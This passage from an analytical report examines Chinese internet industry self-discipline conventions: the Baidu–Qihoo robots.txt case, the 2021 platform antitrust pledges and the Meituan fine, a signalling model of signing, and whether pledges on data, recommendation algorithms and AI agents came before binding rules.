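The 2007 convention refers to "non-members" who violate it, and it is hard to see how a company can violate an agreement it never joined. But CNNIC can only notify such a company or refer it to the authorities, who would still have to find that it had broken a law.

A signature matters less in court, because the definition in Article 3 depends on what a field generally follows. A judge can therefore hold a company to a norm it never promised to observe. The legal duty comes from the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and the convention only helps to prove what that duty requires. A company that signed, however, will find it harder to argue that the norm was unknown or unreasonable.

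### Baidu, Qihoo and the robots.txt file

The dispute that led to the search-engine convention also went to court. Shine's *Court backs Baidu against Qihoo* reports that in August 2012 Qihoo used its browser and search engine to take content from Baidu's websites without permission, ignoring Baidu's robots.txt instructions. Baidu sued for unfair competition, asking for 100 million yuan and for Qihoo to stop taking information from its website and discussion forums.

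Both companies signed the convention that November, while the dispute was still open. Article 7 supported Baidu's position because it required search engines to respect robots.txt. Under Article 8, a website owner must have reasons that the industry generally accepts for limiting what search engines may collect, and may not use robots.txt to compete unfairly. Qihoo could have used this article to argue that Baidu was shutting out a rival. Article 9 required signatories that received a valid notice to delete content they had collected in breach of robots.txt before the convention existed.

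The Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case in October 2013 and ruled in August 2014 that Qihoo had competed unfairly. Press accounts attribute this finding to the robots protocol, which Shine calls a widely accepted industry rule, and do not mention the convention. Qihoo took the content in August 2012, before it joined the convention in November, so it could not have broken the convention by doing so. The convention may still have helped Baidu, because twelve search operators, including Qihoo, had stated in writing that respecting robots.txt was normal practice in their industry.

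Qihoo had to pay Baidu 700,000 yuan, including 500,000 for economic losses, according to China Daily (2014). The court dismissed Baidu's other claims, apparently including its demand that Qihoo stop taking the content. Baidu received 0.7 per cent of the sum it had asked for. Plaintiffs often ask for far more than they can prove, so that percentage overstates Baidu's defeat, but 700,000 yuan was unlikely to deter a large internet company. Deng Zhisong, a partner at Dacheng Law Offices, wrote on Mondaq that low awards in the industry's lawsuits led to a vicious cycle of further unfair competition.

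If a similar case came up under the 2022 interpretation, the court could cite the convention openly. It would first have to establish that search companies generally respect robots.txt, for which Article 7 would be good evidence. It could then use Article 8 to ask whether the website owner had an accepted reason to exclude a particular search engine, so the convention could help either side.

### Are conventions empty?

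When the search-engine convention came out, Zhao Zhanling, a specialist in Chinese information technology law, said it had no legal force and was mainly an attempt to get everyone to agree. He seems to be right about what an association can do to a signatory. ISC could issue warnings and public censure, but it could not make Qihoo pay Baidu anything.

Scholarship on Chinese associations suggests why they might enforce too little or for the wrong purpose. Liang Shangshang (1998), in *论行业协会的反竞争行为*, describes the industry association as a non-profit body that acts on its own initiative under government supervision. But its members are profit-seeking companies, and Liang argues that they often use it to agree on anti-competitive conduct. Although he wrote before ISC existed and was not discussing conventions, his argument applies to them. Members have little reason to punish one another for breaking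 a rule they all break, but they may be eager to punish a newcomer they all dislike. They could abuse the vote in Article 20 of the search-engine convention in this way.

An association's power also depends on what else it controls. According to Kojima, some associations held a monopoly over permits. Falling out with one of them was a serious risk for a company, whatever the association's convention said about penalties. The more the decoupling reform succeeds, the fewer threats an association can make beyond bad publicity. CAICT has more leverage because it also certifies AI systems.

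Convention clauses are most likely to have some legal effect when they regulate competition and describe a specific business practice. A judge can check whether a search engine obeyed a robots.txt file, and a rival that loses traffic has a reason to sue. A promise to resist "harmful information" or to uphold the spirit of the internet is much harder for a court to assess, and a competitor would rarely gain from suing over it. Foreign critics of the 2002 pledge nevertheless concentrated on censorship.

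AIIA's 2024 Commitments could in principle count as evidence under the 2022 interpretation, since they come from an industry body. A plaintiff would still have to show that AI developers generally follow them and that a breach harmed competition as well as another business or consumers. This would be difficult for the promise to test models before release. A developer that skips the tests may save time and money, but a competitor would struggle to show what it lost as a result.

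## What signing tells regulators: the platform pledges of 2021

Associations can do little to a company that breaks a convention, but a regulator may still want companies to sign if signing shows which of them intend to comply. The events of 2021 allow a rough test of this. In April SAMR, the competition regulator, obtained a letter of commitment from each of 34 internet companies. It then opened a case against one of them, the food delivery company Meituan, over the practice Meituan had just promised to avoid. In July 33 companies signed a convention on antitrust self-discipline.

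### From the guidelines to the Meituan fine

The campaign followed a change in Party policy. In December 2020 the Politburo and the annual economic work conference called for stronger antitrust enforcement and curbs on the "disorderly expansion of capital". SAMR began investigating Alibaba that month. Kawashima Fujio's *中国におけるデジタルプラットフォーム事業者の規制強化* (2022) reports that, until then, some had seen platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent as a "sanctuary" from the Anti-Monopoly Law.

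| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | The State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission issues guidelines for platforms |
| 10 April | SAMR fines Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan |
| 13 April | SAMR, CAC and the tax authority meet 34 companies |
| 14–16 April | SAMR publishes the companies' letters of commitment |
| 26 April | SAMR announces its investigation of Meituan |
| 13 July | 33 companies sign the antitrust convention |
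| 8 October | SAMR fines Meituan 3.442 billion yuan |

The February guidelines explain how existing law applies to platforms. Under Article 3, the Anti-Monopoly Law's basic rules and analytical framework cover every business in the platform economy. SAMR could therefore punish Alibaba in April for conduct that went back to 2015.

Alibaba was fined for "choose one of two" (二选一), the practice of stopping a platform's merchants from selling on rival platforms. The fine was 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales. Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021) points out that the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid 8 per cent in 2015, and that the law allows up to 10 per cent. Alibaba also received a letter of "administrative guidance" with 16 requirements, and had to report on its compliance for three years.

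On 12 April SAMR published a much smaller case, in which the Shanghai regulator had fined Sherpa's, a meal delivery service for English speakers, about 1.17 million yuan for the same practice. Xie Shipo (2021), of the law firm Han Kun, argued that platforms should take more notice of this fine because it was small and so disproved the common view that antitrust enforcement was only for giants. Shanghai had decided the case at the end of 2020, so SAMR may have timed its publication to make that point.

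### The meeting and the letters

The companies at the 13 April meeting included Tencent, Baidu, JD.com and Meituan. *China warns online platform companies to halt anti-competitive practices*, Asian Legal Business' summary of SAMR's press release, reports that the companies had one month to inspect themselves and correct every problem. Regulators would punish any forced exclusivity they found afterwards more heavily. The agenda also covered counterfeit goods, data leaks and tax evasion, which helps explain why CAC and the tax authority took part.

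SAMR also asked each company for a public promise to obey the law, which would appear on SAMR's website that week. It published 12 letters on Wednesday 14 April, according to CGTN's *China's Big Techs pledge compliance after Alibaba's anti-trust $2.8b fine* (2021). Hinnant, writing for TechNode, counted 11 more on Thursday. *China antitrust* (Qu and Hu, 2021) reported the last 11, including Alibaba's, on Friday. All 34 companies had complied within three days of the meeting.

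The letters shared a promise to compete fairly and obey antitrust law, and each company added points about its own business. According to Caixin's *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China’s Antitrust Laws* (2021), JD.com, Suning and Vipshop promised not to force exclusivity, while Pinduoduo and the grocery service Dingdong Maicai promised to avoid improper pricing. ByteDance's letter had 13 points. Caixin's *China’s Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms’ Vows of Virtue* (2021) adds that ByteDance and Kuaishou promised to clear their video platforms of shoddy goods and unsafe food, and that Tencent promised to take down illegal advertising.

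These additions could have been informative, because a company usually knows its own weaknesses better than a regulator does. However, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, the annual report from SAMR's 国家反垄断局, mentions individual lists of problems for the companies to correct ("一企一单"). It is unclear whether the companies had their lists before they wrote the letters. If they did, Tencent's promise about advertising may only have repeated what officials had told it.

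### Three messages

Most obviously, the letters were a promise from the companies to SAMR that they would comply. The promise added almost nothing to the companies' duties, because they already had to obey the Anti-Monopoly Law. It could only be useful to SAMR as evidence of what each company intended to do.

SAMR was also telling the companies that exclusivity was now a target, which was news to an industry that had seen little antitrust enforcement. The companies had already learned most of this from the Alibaba fine and the meeting, but the letters put it on record in each company's own name. After promising not to force merchants into exclusive deals, a company could hardly claim not to have known the practice was a problem.

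The public was the third audience. SAMR asked people to help monitor whether the companies kept their pledges, and Meituan accepted "social supervision" in its letter. A restaurant that Meituan pressed to leave a rival platform could now quote that letter in a complaint.

The letters may also have reassured investors. Meituan's shares rose nearly 4 per cent on the day its letter appeared, and JD.com's rose more than 2 per cent. But both had fallen earlier in the week, and Caixin attributed Alibaba's 8 per cent gain that week to relief that its penalty did not include a forced sale of assets. Any effect of the letters is hard to separate from that relief.

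### The July convention

The companies' second set of promises was a more conventional self-discipline document. On 13 July, at ISC's annual China Internet Conference in Beijing, 33 companies signed the Convention on Anti-Monopoly Self-Discipline for Internet Platform Operators (互联网平台经营者反垄断自律公约). TechNode (2021) dates the signing to 15 July, probably confusing it with ISC's announcement, which MLex's *Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, other Internet companies sign antitrust self-discipline convention* (2021) places on that day.

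Press reports agree that CAICT's Intellectual Property Centre had a leading part in the drafting, but differ slightly on the companies' role. *Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and 30 other Big Tech firms sign voluntary antitrust*, in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, names technology companies and the centre as joint drafters. uSMART's *阿里、騰訊及京東等33家互聯網平台簽署行業反壟斷自律公約*, which relays a Southern Metropolis Daily report, also describes joint work. Brattle's *China Competition Policy & IP Monthly Update* (2021) describes the centre as drafting the text with contributions from several well-known platforms. None of these accounts gives SAMR a role, although it enforces antitrust law.

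The title of the 2024 Commitments uses the same word as the April letters. But of the 2021 pledges, the July convention has the closest institutional connection to the Commitments, because CAICT was involved in drafting it and also runs AIIA's secretariat.

The convention has 14 clauses. Competing platforms may not fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts, and they must notify SAMR of mergers above the legal threshold. Dominant platforms may not:

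- impose exclusivity without good reason
- refuse to deal
- tie products together or attach unreasonable conditions
- use data and algorithms to charge similar customers different prices

Most of what the platforms pledged was already law. SAMR had fined Alibaba for exclusivity under Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, and on 2 July it had published draft penalties for price discrimination based on customer data. ISC's Intellectual Property Working Committee was to supervise compliance. MIIT, the ministry above CAICT, publicly associated itself with the event by joining ISC in giving the companies a plaque.

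Antitrust regulators have reason to be wary of self-discipline agreements between competitors. Ten days after the ceremony, the Jiangxi regulator punished a concrete association in Fengcheng and eight of its members for fixing prices, limiting output and dividing the market under an "industry self-discipline group agreement". Fines and confiscated profits totalled 286 million yuan.

In June the Chongqing regulator had fined two concrete producers in Fengdu county over a similar "self-discipline" pact. According to 国家反垄断局, the two posted staff in each other's offices to inspect sales contracts and track delivery trucks by satellite. They enforced their pact far more closely than ISC is likely to enforce the platform convention, because each gained directly from holding the other to the agreed price.

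### A small model of signing

A signal is an act that lets an observer infer something hidden about the actor, because different kinds of actor would choose differently. Signing a pledge signals compliance only if non-compliant companies are less likely to sign. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when that happens.

Suppose a regulator cannot tell which of two companies is compliant and which is not. Signing is worth 5 to either company, perhaps in official goodwill. Each compares that benefit, minus the burden of signing, with what happens if it refuses.

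| Situation | Compliant company signs / refuses | Non-compliant company signs / refuses | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing is cheap | 5 − 1 = 4 / 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 / 0 | Both |
| Regulator audits signatories | 5 − 1 = 4 / 0 | 5 − 8 = −3 / 0 | Compliant company only |
| Regulator audits signatories and penalises refusal | 5 − 1 = 4 / −10 | 5 − 8 = −3 / −10 | Both |

When the cost of signing is low, both companies sign and the regulator learns nothing. If it thought a given company had a 50 per cent chance of being compliant before seeing the signature, it should still think so afterwards. Audits raise the non-compliant company's cost to 8, perhaps because inspectors would find its violations. That company then does not sign, so a signature identifies the compliant one.

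A loss of 10 for refusing removes this information again, because the non-compliant company would rather sign and take an expected loss of 3. A company signs if its cost of signing is less than 5 plus the penalty for refusal, so any penalty above 3 is enough to make the non-compliant company sign. With a penalty of 10, only a company whose cost of signing exceeded 15 would refuse, and its refusal would be very informative. So a regulator that pushes hard for every company to sign loses most of the information the list could have provided.

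For the signature to be informative, the audits must also depend on it. If the regulator inspects every company anyway, a non-compliant company runs the same risk of discovery whether or not it signs. The extra 7 points are then a penalty for breaking the law, not for signing. Inspecting everyone may still be excellent enforcement.

The April letters are closest to the situation with a penalty for refusal. SAMR planned follow-up inspections and did check the companies' self-inspections, but it had summoned the 34 companies before any signed, and there is no sign that a company could have avoided inspection by withholding its letter. There is also no report of a formal penalty for refusing, so the loss of 10 represents what a company might reasonably have feared. A public refusal days after an 18.2 billion yuan fine would probably have drawn SAMR's attention.

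Signing the July convention seems to have added little burden, since the duties were mostly legal obligations already. Press reports mention no deadline and no threat against companies that stayed away, so refusing would have been less risky than in April. But regulators would also have learned less from a refusal, because a company could have stayed out for many ordinary reasons.

All 34 companies signed in April. This does not prove that the letters were uninformative, since all 34 might have been compliant. Testing whether the letters were informative requires a signatory that the regulator later found to have broken the law.

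### The Meituan test

Meituan's letter was in the first batch, on 14 April. In it, the company promised to "consciously maintain market order" and not to force merchants to "pick one of two" through "unreasonable means". Twelve days later, SAMR announced that it was investigating Meituan for forcing merchants to choose between platforms (Wang and Cheng, 2021, *Meituan under investigation over alleged monopolistic behavior*). More than two weeks remained in the one-month period for self-correction.

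SAMR announced its decision on 8 October. *China's antitrust enforcer fines food delivery platform US$534 million for exclusivity arrangements* (Han, van Opstal and colleagues, 2021) describes the exclusivity system Meituan had operated since 2018. Restaurants that accepted exclusivity received more traffic and subsidies, while those that declined paid higher commissions and waited longer to get online. Meituan tracked whether its exclusive restaurants had registered with competitors, and those it caught could drop in the search rankings, lose their deposits or have their pages suspended. SAMR ordered the company to return 1.289 billion yuan in exclusivity deposits, in addition to the fine.

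Meituan, which had broken the law for three years, therefore signed as promptly as any other company. Alibaba also signed, days after it was fined, but SAMR already knew about Alibaba's violations. Meituan is the better test because its case was still open. The result fits the model, since signing did not distinguish companies with a record of violations from the rest.

SAMR does not seem to have treated the letter as a sign of innocence. According to 国家反垄断局, SAMR opened the case after extensive checks and detailed study. If that work was as thorough as this suggests, some of it must have predated the letter. SAMR built the case on supplier agreements, staff appraisals, training materials, internal messages, and interviews with employees, agents, restaurants and rival platforms, which are kinds of evidence that a letter of commitment does not contain.

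Meituan eventually gave SAMR important evidence that the investigators did not yet have, according to uSMART's *美團將上繳34.42億元"反壟斷罰款", 為今年以來第4家遭罰款3%企業* (2021). This was more informative than a pledge because such evidence can be checked and can harm the company that provides it. SAMR counted it in Meituan's favour when setting the fine.

It is less clear whether Meituan broke its April promise. The letter concerned future conduct, and most of the conduct in the decision came before it. SAMR credited Meituan with stopping the practice during the investigation, which suggests that some exclusivity continued after 14 April. But SAMR's summary gives no date for this, and the company may have needed time to end thousands of contracts. So although the October fine is good evidence that a violator signed the letter, it is weak evidence that Meituan signed in bad faith.

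The size of Meituan's fine does not suggest an extra penalty for breaking a pledge. SAMR could have fined the company up to 10 per cent of its previous year's sales (Caixin, 2021), but it took 3 per cent. Alibaba, which had made no such pledge before its fine, paid 4 per cent. A reduction for Meituan's cooperation may have hidden a small surcharge, but the pledge is not among the reported reasons for the amount. If companies expect no extra penalty for breaking a pledge, even a company that plans to continue a violation has little reason not to sign.

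SAMR did not take the restaurants' signatures as evidence that they preferred to sell through one platform, which is similar to the reasoning in the model. It considered that many had no real choice but to accept exclusivity, because Meituan gave worse terms to those that refused. The companies' own letters to SAMR should be read with the same caution.

### The shadow of hierarchy

According to the political science theory of the "shadow of hierarchy", companies adopt and follow their own rules because the state credibly threatens to impose something worse if they do not. The companies gain some control over the content of the rules, and the state saves the effort of making and enforcing its own. The theory predicts that self-regulation will weaken if the threat fades.

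The theory explains the timing of the 2021 pledges well. Within a week of the Alibaba fine, companies that had long faced little antitrust enforcement all promised to comply. They faced a one-month deadline and the threat of heavier penalties. The July convention also came under strong pressure. Six days earlier, SAMR had announced fines for 22 mergers that companies had failed to report. The mergers involved Alibaba, Tencent, Didi, Suning and Meituan, all of which had sent letters in April.

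It explains less well what the companies received in return. In the usual account, a company that regulates itself can hope to avoid state action. Meituan's letter did not protect it, and on 24 July, eleven days after Tencent signed the convention, SAMR ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music licences. SAMR may have been more lenient with others, since Alibaba, Meituan and Sherpa's were the only platforms fined for abuse of dominance in its 2021 figures. But many of the remaining companies were probably not dominant in any market, so the law on abuse of dominance would not have applied to them.

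The April letters also involved little self-regulation. SAMR called the meeting, requested the promises, set the timetable and published the results, and the companies mainly promised to obey an existing law. The meeting's official name, "administrative guidance", is a better description. In administrative guidance, officials ask for something without issuing a formal order, and the company knows what other powers they have.

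The July convention fits the theory better, because companies helped to write it and their own association was to supervise it. But the theory tends to treat the state as a single actor, and here the threat came from SAMR while the drafter and the plaque came from MIIT's side. A company could have signed partly to please MIIT, whatever it expected from SAMR. CAICT may also have wanted a role for itself in a field that another regulator was rapidly taking over. There is no direct evidence for either motive, but the shadow of hierarchy would not account for either.

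In its report on 2021, SAMR said forced exclusivity on platforms had "basically stopped." Even if this is accurate, the pledges deserve only a small part of the credit. SAMR had imposed two very large fines, inspected the other companies and threatened heavier penalties, and any of these could have ended the practice without the pledges.

Regulators still combine self-discipline with threats. In the newer antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms, they encourage companies to build their own compliance systems and remind them of their legal liability for violations. After the release of such guidelines in February 2026, Beijing regulators summoned 12 platforms, including Meituan and JD.com, over practices that harmed merchants and misled consumers, according to Jiemian News' *Beijing summons major platforms as scrutiny of "involution" intensifies*. The authorities said they would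 disclose violations publicly and act more harshly against repeat offenders.

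## Conventions that preceded rules: data, algorithms and AI agents

In 2021 the platforms mostly promised to obey existing law. Other conventions cover subjects on which China had little law when companies signed them. One possible interpretation is that the regulator uses these conventions as trials, letting companies try out a set of duties, seeing which ones work, and then making those compulsory. If this is right, companies could treat a new convention as advance notice of regulation, and outsiders could use it to predict what will be regulated.

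A convention's earlier date does not by itself support this reading, because both texts may respond to the same scandal and a rule usually takes longer to write. It would be better evidence if the rule used distinctive terms from the convention, and better still if the rule's drafters had learned from how companies applied those terms.

### The data-flow conventions of 2016

CAICT, MIIT's research institute, has itself described its convention on "data flow", the sharing and sale of data between companies, as running ahead of the law. USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China, reported on the draft in *CAICT Drafts Secure Data Flow Industry Convention* (2016). CAICT led the drafting under the guidance of CAC and MIIT, and 49 Chinese organisations took part, including the three big telecom operators, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. China had not legislated because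 data ownership, trading and security were all contentious. CAICT wanted the convention to fill this gap and encourage companies to exchange data. The main concerns about the draft were what it meant by "data" and whether a certification programme would follow.

CAICT released the first version of the Data Flows Convention on 27 April and a second on 1 July, by which time more than 80 companies had joined. According to USITO's *CAICT releases 2nd version of the Data Flows Convention*, CAICT said it had established the convention "ahead of laws and regulations".

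For personal data this was only partly true. That July, lawyers at Han Kun noted that China had no dedicated cybersecurity law in force, but that several laws and regulations already required companies to protect users' personal information and to act when it leaked. Lawmakers were also drafting a broader statute, the Cybersecurity Law. They had published the first draft in July 2015 and released the second on 5 July 2016, four days after CAICT's second version (Covington, *China Releases Second Draft of Cybersecurity Law*, 2016).

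Five years later, China adopted two general data laws, the Data Security Law (DSL) and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). Most of the convention's main terms have some counterpart in these laws.

| Second version of the convention, July 2016 | Data laws of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Users can choose, obtain, correct, withdraw and delete their personal data | PIPL Articles 15 and 44–47 give individuals similar rights |
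| Companies may not obtain data illegally | DSL Article 32 has the same prohibition |
| Companies assess the risks when data changes hands | PIPL Article 55 requires an assessment before a company gives personal information to another; DSL Article 30 requires regular assessments for "important data" |
| Third-party data platforms disclose relevant information promptly | DSL Article 33 requires intermediaries to ask where data came from, check both parties' identities and keep records |
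| Companies have lawful rights in data they collect or generate | DSL Article 7 protects rights and interests in data without defining them |

The closest match is in users' rights, but it is weak evidence that the convention served as a trial for the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar list and is dated 27 April 2016, the day CAICT released the first version of the convention. Chinese lawmakers could have taken the rights from there, or from the general debate on privacy, rather than from the convention. The 2021 laws also changed what a breach could cost. Under Article 66 of PIPL, a serious violation can lead to a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

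CAICT was more original on companies' rights in data and on the trade in data, the areas where the law followed it least. In December 2021, five years after the conventions named after data circulation, CAICT published a white paper on big data, *大数据白皮书*. It judged that the basic structure of China's data law was in place, but that the institutions and market rules for data circulation were still at an early, exploratory stage.

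### The committee on recommendation algorithms

The algorithms that choose which items each user of an app sees are a better-documented case. They became a political problem in China through Toutiao, a ByteDance app that was the country's most popular news app by 2016. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now software was choosing the stories. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, considers this shift the core reason for the regulation that followed.

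In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran three articles criticizing such algorithms on consecutive days. The last one called for both self-discipline by companies and better regulation by the government. In April 2018 CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

In early 2019 CAC had AIIA, the AI industry alliance, set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led it, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. Sheehan reconstructs its first year from a slide deck AIIA put online in 2020. The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and the leading platforms, and chose to work on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI) and software that detects illegal content.

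The committee drafted a self-discipline pledge for recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose, and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and in finance. By 2020 AIIA had turned these requirements into an official evaluation and offered certificates for "trustworthy" recommendation systems in news. A certificate did not give a company full legal protection, but it helped the company sell to government buyers and see where regulation was going.

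All three promises have counterparts in the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, which CAC and three other departments brought into force on 1 March 2022. The provisions are most concrete on user choice, allowing users to turn recommendations off and to select or delete the tags that a service uses to personalise their feed. The promise of a healthy online culture corresponds to a duty to "actively transmit positive energy" and a requirement that staff be able to intervene in lists of hot topics to keep them in line with "mainstream value orientations". The provisions match the promise on user data less closely, and much of the detail is in other legislation. They list both 2021 data laws among their legal bases.

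Sheehan calls the pledge, the standards and the certificates together a rough sketch of where the rules were headed. This seems fair, but there are several reasons to doubt that the pledge also served as a trial of those rules.

CAC was already writing its own rules. In 2019 it published a draft requiring services that push personalised information to build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values and allow manual override, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese regulators to impose obligations for AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’* (2019). CAC issued the final version that December, less than a year after it had the committee set up. Providers had to use their algorithms to present "positive" content and resist "negative" content, and to respect users' right to make selections, though the rule did not explain what this right meant in practice. Two of the pledge's three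 promises therefore appeared in a binding rule at about the same time as in the pledge.

Sheehan describes Chinese technology regulation as highly iterative. Regulators issue a rule quickly, see where it falls short, and then issue another. The vague right to make selections in the 2019 rule became the right to switch off recommendations in the 2022 provisions, so the earlier rule is at least as plausible a trial version as the pledge. The provisions' ban on using algorithms to generate fake news comes even more clearly from an earlier rule. In notes to DigiChina's translation, Graham Webster points out that the ban parallels Article 11 of the rules on online audio and video that CAC issued in November 2019.

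Other parts of the 2022 provisions addressed issues outside CAC's original concerns and match none of the promises Sheehan reports. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery algorithms pushed couriers to run red lights, causing a public outcry. Advisers who worked on the provisions told Sheehan that the outcry led to the clause protecting workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. He thinks SAMR, the competition regulator, probably asked for the ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices when it became a co-signatory. The provisions also created the algorithm registry, a government database where companies must file information about certain algorithms. According to Sheehan, the registry became a reusable tool for later AI regulations, so it may have mattered more than the parts of the provisions that the pledge anticipated.

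There is also little evidence that anyone learned from how the pledge worked in practice. Sheehan names no signatories and reports no results from companies that followed it. The certification scheme looks more like a trial, because evaluators could check real recommendation systems against written requirements and see which requirements companies could meet. But there is no direct evidence that CAC used such results when it drafted the provisions.

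A change in policy may explain the sequence just as well. According to Sheehan, CAC left much to companies' self-regulation from 2015 to 2019 and became far more hands-on from 2020 to 2022. In December 2020, the Party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the issues that internet law should address. CAC may have turned to rules because it decided that pledges were too weak, rather than because it had tested them and kept the parts that worked.

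The same committee also studied deepfakes for the same regulator at the same time. It collected examples of the technology and worked on ways to detect fakes, but Sheehan reports no pledge on deepfakes. A binding rule still took effect in January 2023, ten months after the rule on recommendation algorithms. Companies influenced the deepfake rule by other means. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake", and CAC later used the new term in the title of its rule. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the algorithm rule would have come without a pledge.

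### Two AIIA pledges from 2019

AIIA also published a general AI pledge in 2019. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), the alliance released the draft on 31 May and invited comments until 30 June. This pledge is easy to confuse with the committee's pledge on recommendation algorithms because both came from the alliance within about a year, CAICT was behind both, and Sheehan does not give the title of the committee's pledge.

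The two pledges are probably separate documents. One is titled "Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), and its preamble covers AI development and use in general. Sheehan places the other within the committee's work on recommendation algorithms. A general AI pledge could well mention user data and choice, but a promise to spread a healthy online culture fits a news feed and hardly applies to a factory robot or a medical scanner. Some doubt remains without a full text of the committee's pledge.

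The committee's pledge preceded a binding rule on its own subject by about two years, but this does not show that the Joint Pledge or AIIA's later general pledges on AI also preceded binding rules on their subjects.

### The agent conventions of 2026

The newest conventions concern AI agents, which raise a problem that chatbots mostly do not. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers advising companies on agents, explains that an agent can act wrongly as well as give wrong answers. For example, a customer service agent that should only look up orders might issue refunds if it has too much access. An agent may also need access to a user's e-mail, files or payments to be useful, so it can collect far more personal information than the task requires.

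In July 2026 ISC released a convention on how AI agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine among the first 31 signatories. ISC also released a convention at the same time for mini-programs, the small applications that run inside a larger app. Press reports describe the purpose of the agent convention but not its individual duties. PIPL already covered the collection, processing and use of personal information, so the convention probably helped by working out what existing duties mean for a new kind of product.

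Officials and standards bodies had started on agents before ISC did, and they continued afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April | Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction services | Binding from 15 July |
| 8 May | Implementation Opinions on AI agents | Government policy |
| 1 July | Security guidelines for deploying and using agents | Technical guidance |
| July | ISC convention on personal information and agents | Pledge |
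| 21 July | Seven national standards on connecting agents | Technical guidance |
| 29 July | Draft security requirements for interaction between agents | Open for comment until 12 August |
| 4 November | Convention on the development of agents | Pledge |

CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued the May Opinions, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The July security guidelines came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. They are meant to help users run agents in line with the data laws and other existing legislation, as USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* explains. TC260 also produced the later draft on interaction between agents, which Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI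 Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) tracks. The standards on connecting agents include a traceable identity code for each agent, and more than 2,000 codes had been issued by the time the standards were presented, etnet reported.

Earlier in the year, AIIA's safety committee had studied agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model execute commands and read files on a user's computer. The resulting guide, AIIA (2026), covers how to deploy, use and remove these agents, and includes a checklist for companies. CAICT and Tencent's cloud business were among the main writers. Companies that signed ISC's convention in July therefore already had plenty of official and semi-official advice.

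On 4 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both announced that they would shut down their agent features on 15 July, the day the binding measures on humanlike AI took effect, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026). Doubao attributed this to product adjustments, but the shared date makes it likely that the measures played a part. No company is reported to have withdrawn a product because of the ISC convention. The comparison is imperfect, since the measures target services that imitate human interaction, while the convention concerns personal information.

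CAICT and its partners launched the November convention at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Its eight measures include risk assessment, monitoring, and a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent when it behaves abnormally, according to 联合早报. Users are to keep the final say over important matters. The initiators also promise to guard against misuse of personal information, excessive flattery and manipulation of users' thinking, and to give minors and older people more protection. They want open interfaces and a clear division of authority and responsibility to help agents from different companies work together.

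The May Opinions came before the convention. They call for stronger industry self-discipline, and CAICT described the convention it developed with the companies as a concrete step to carry them out, according to IT Home's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. The forum that hosted the launch also shared its theme with an official global initiative on connecting agents that CAC and other organisations had proposed in July, described in CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*.

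At least one duty appeared in a rule before it appeared in the convention. The initiators promise to resist using agents for "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), and 联合早报 gives the example of AI that monitors couriers and ride-hailing drivers. The clause on workers in the 2022 provisions already addressed similar practices.

A binding law on agents may still follow. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation. If a future law requires circuit breakers, the November convention will look like its forerunner, though lawmakers may have taken the idea from the policy and technical guidance that came before the convention.

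### Which came first

Other conventions can be compared with the rules on their subject in the same way.

| Subject | Pledge | Rule or policy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet content | ISC, 2002 | State Council measures, 2000 | Rule first |
| Search engines and robots.txt | ISC, 2012 | Network Data Security Management Regulations, 2025 | Pledge first; the rule covers part of the subject |
| Data flow | CAICT, 2016 | Data laws, 2021 | Pledge first; older rules on personal information |
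| Recommendation algorithms | AIIA committee, 2019–2020 | CAC rules, December 2019 and March 2022 | Side by side |
| Deepfakes | None reported | CAC rules, November 2019 and January 2023 | Rule without a pledge |
| Platform antitrust | 33 companies, July 2021 | Guidelines, February 2021 | Rule first |
| Individually run media accounts | 16 platforms, July 2023 | Algorithm provisions, March 2022 | Rule first on recommendations |
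| Cloud security | Eight providers, September 2023 | Existing laws | Rule first |
| Minors and AI | 40 organisations, September 2025 | Measures on humanlike AI, April 2026 | Pledge first |
| Negative content about companies | Platforms under CAC guidance, June 2026 | No separate rule reported | Pledge only |
| Agents and personal information | ISC, July 2026 | PIPL, 2021; Opinions, May 2026 | Rule and policy first |
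| Online marketing | Eight companies, October 2026 | Advertising and consumer laws | Rule first |
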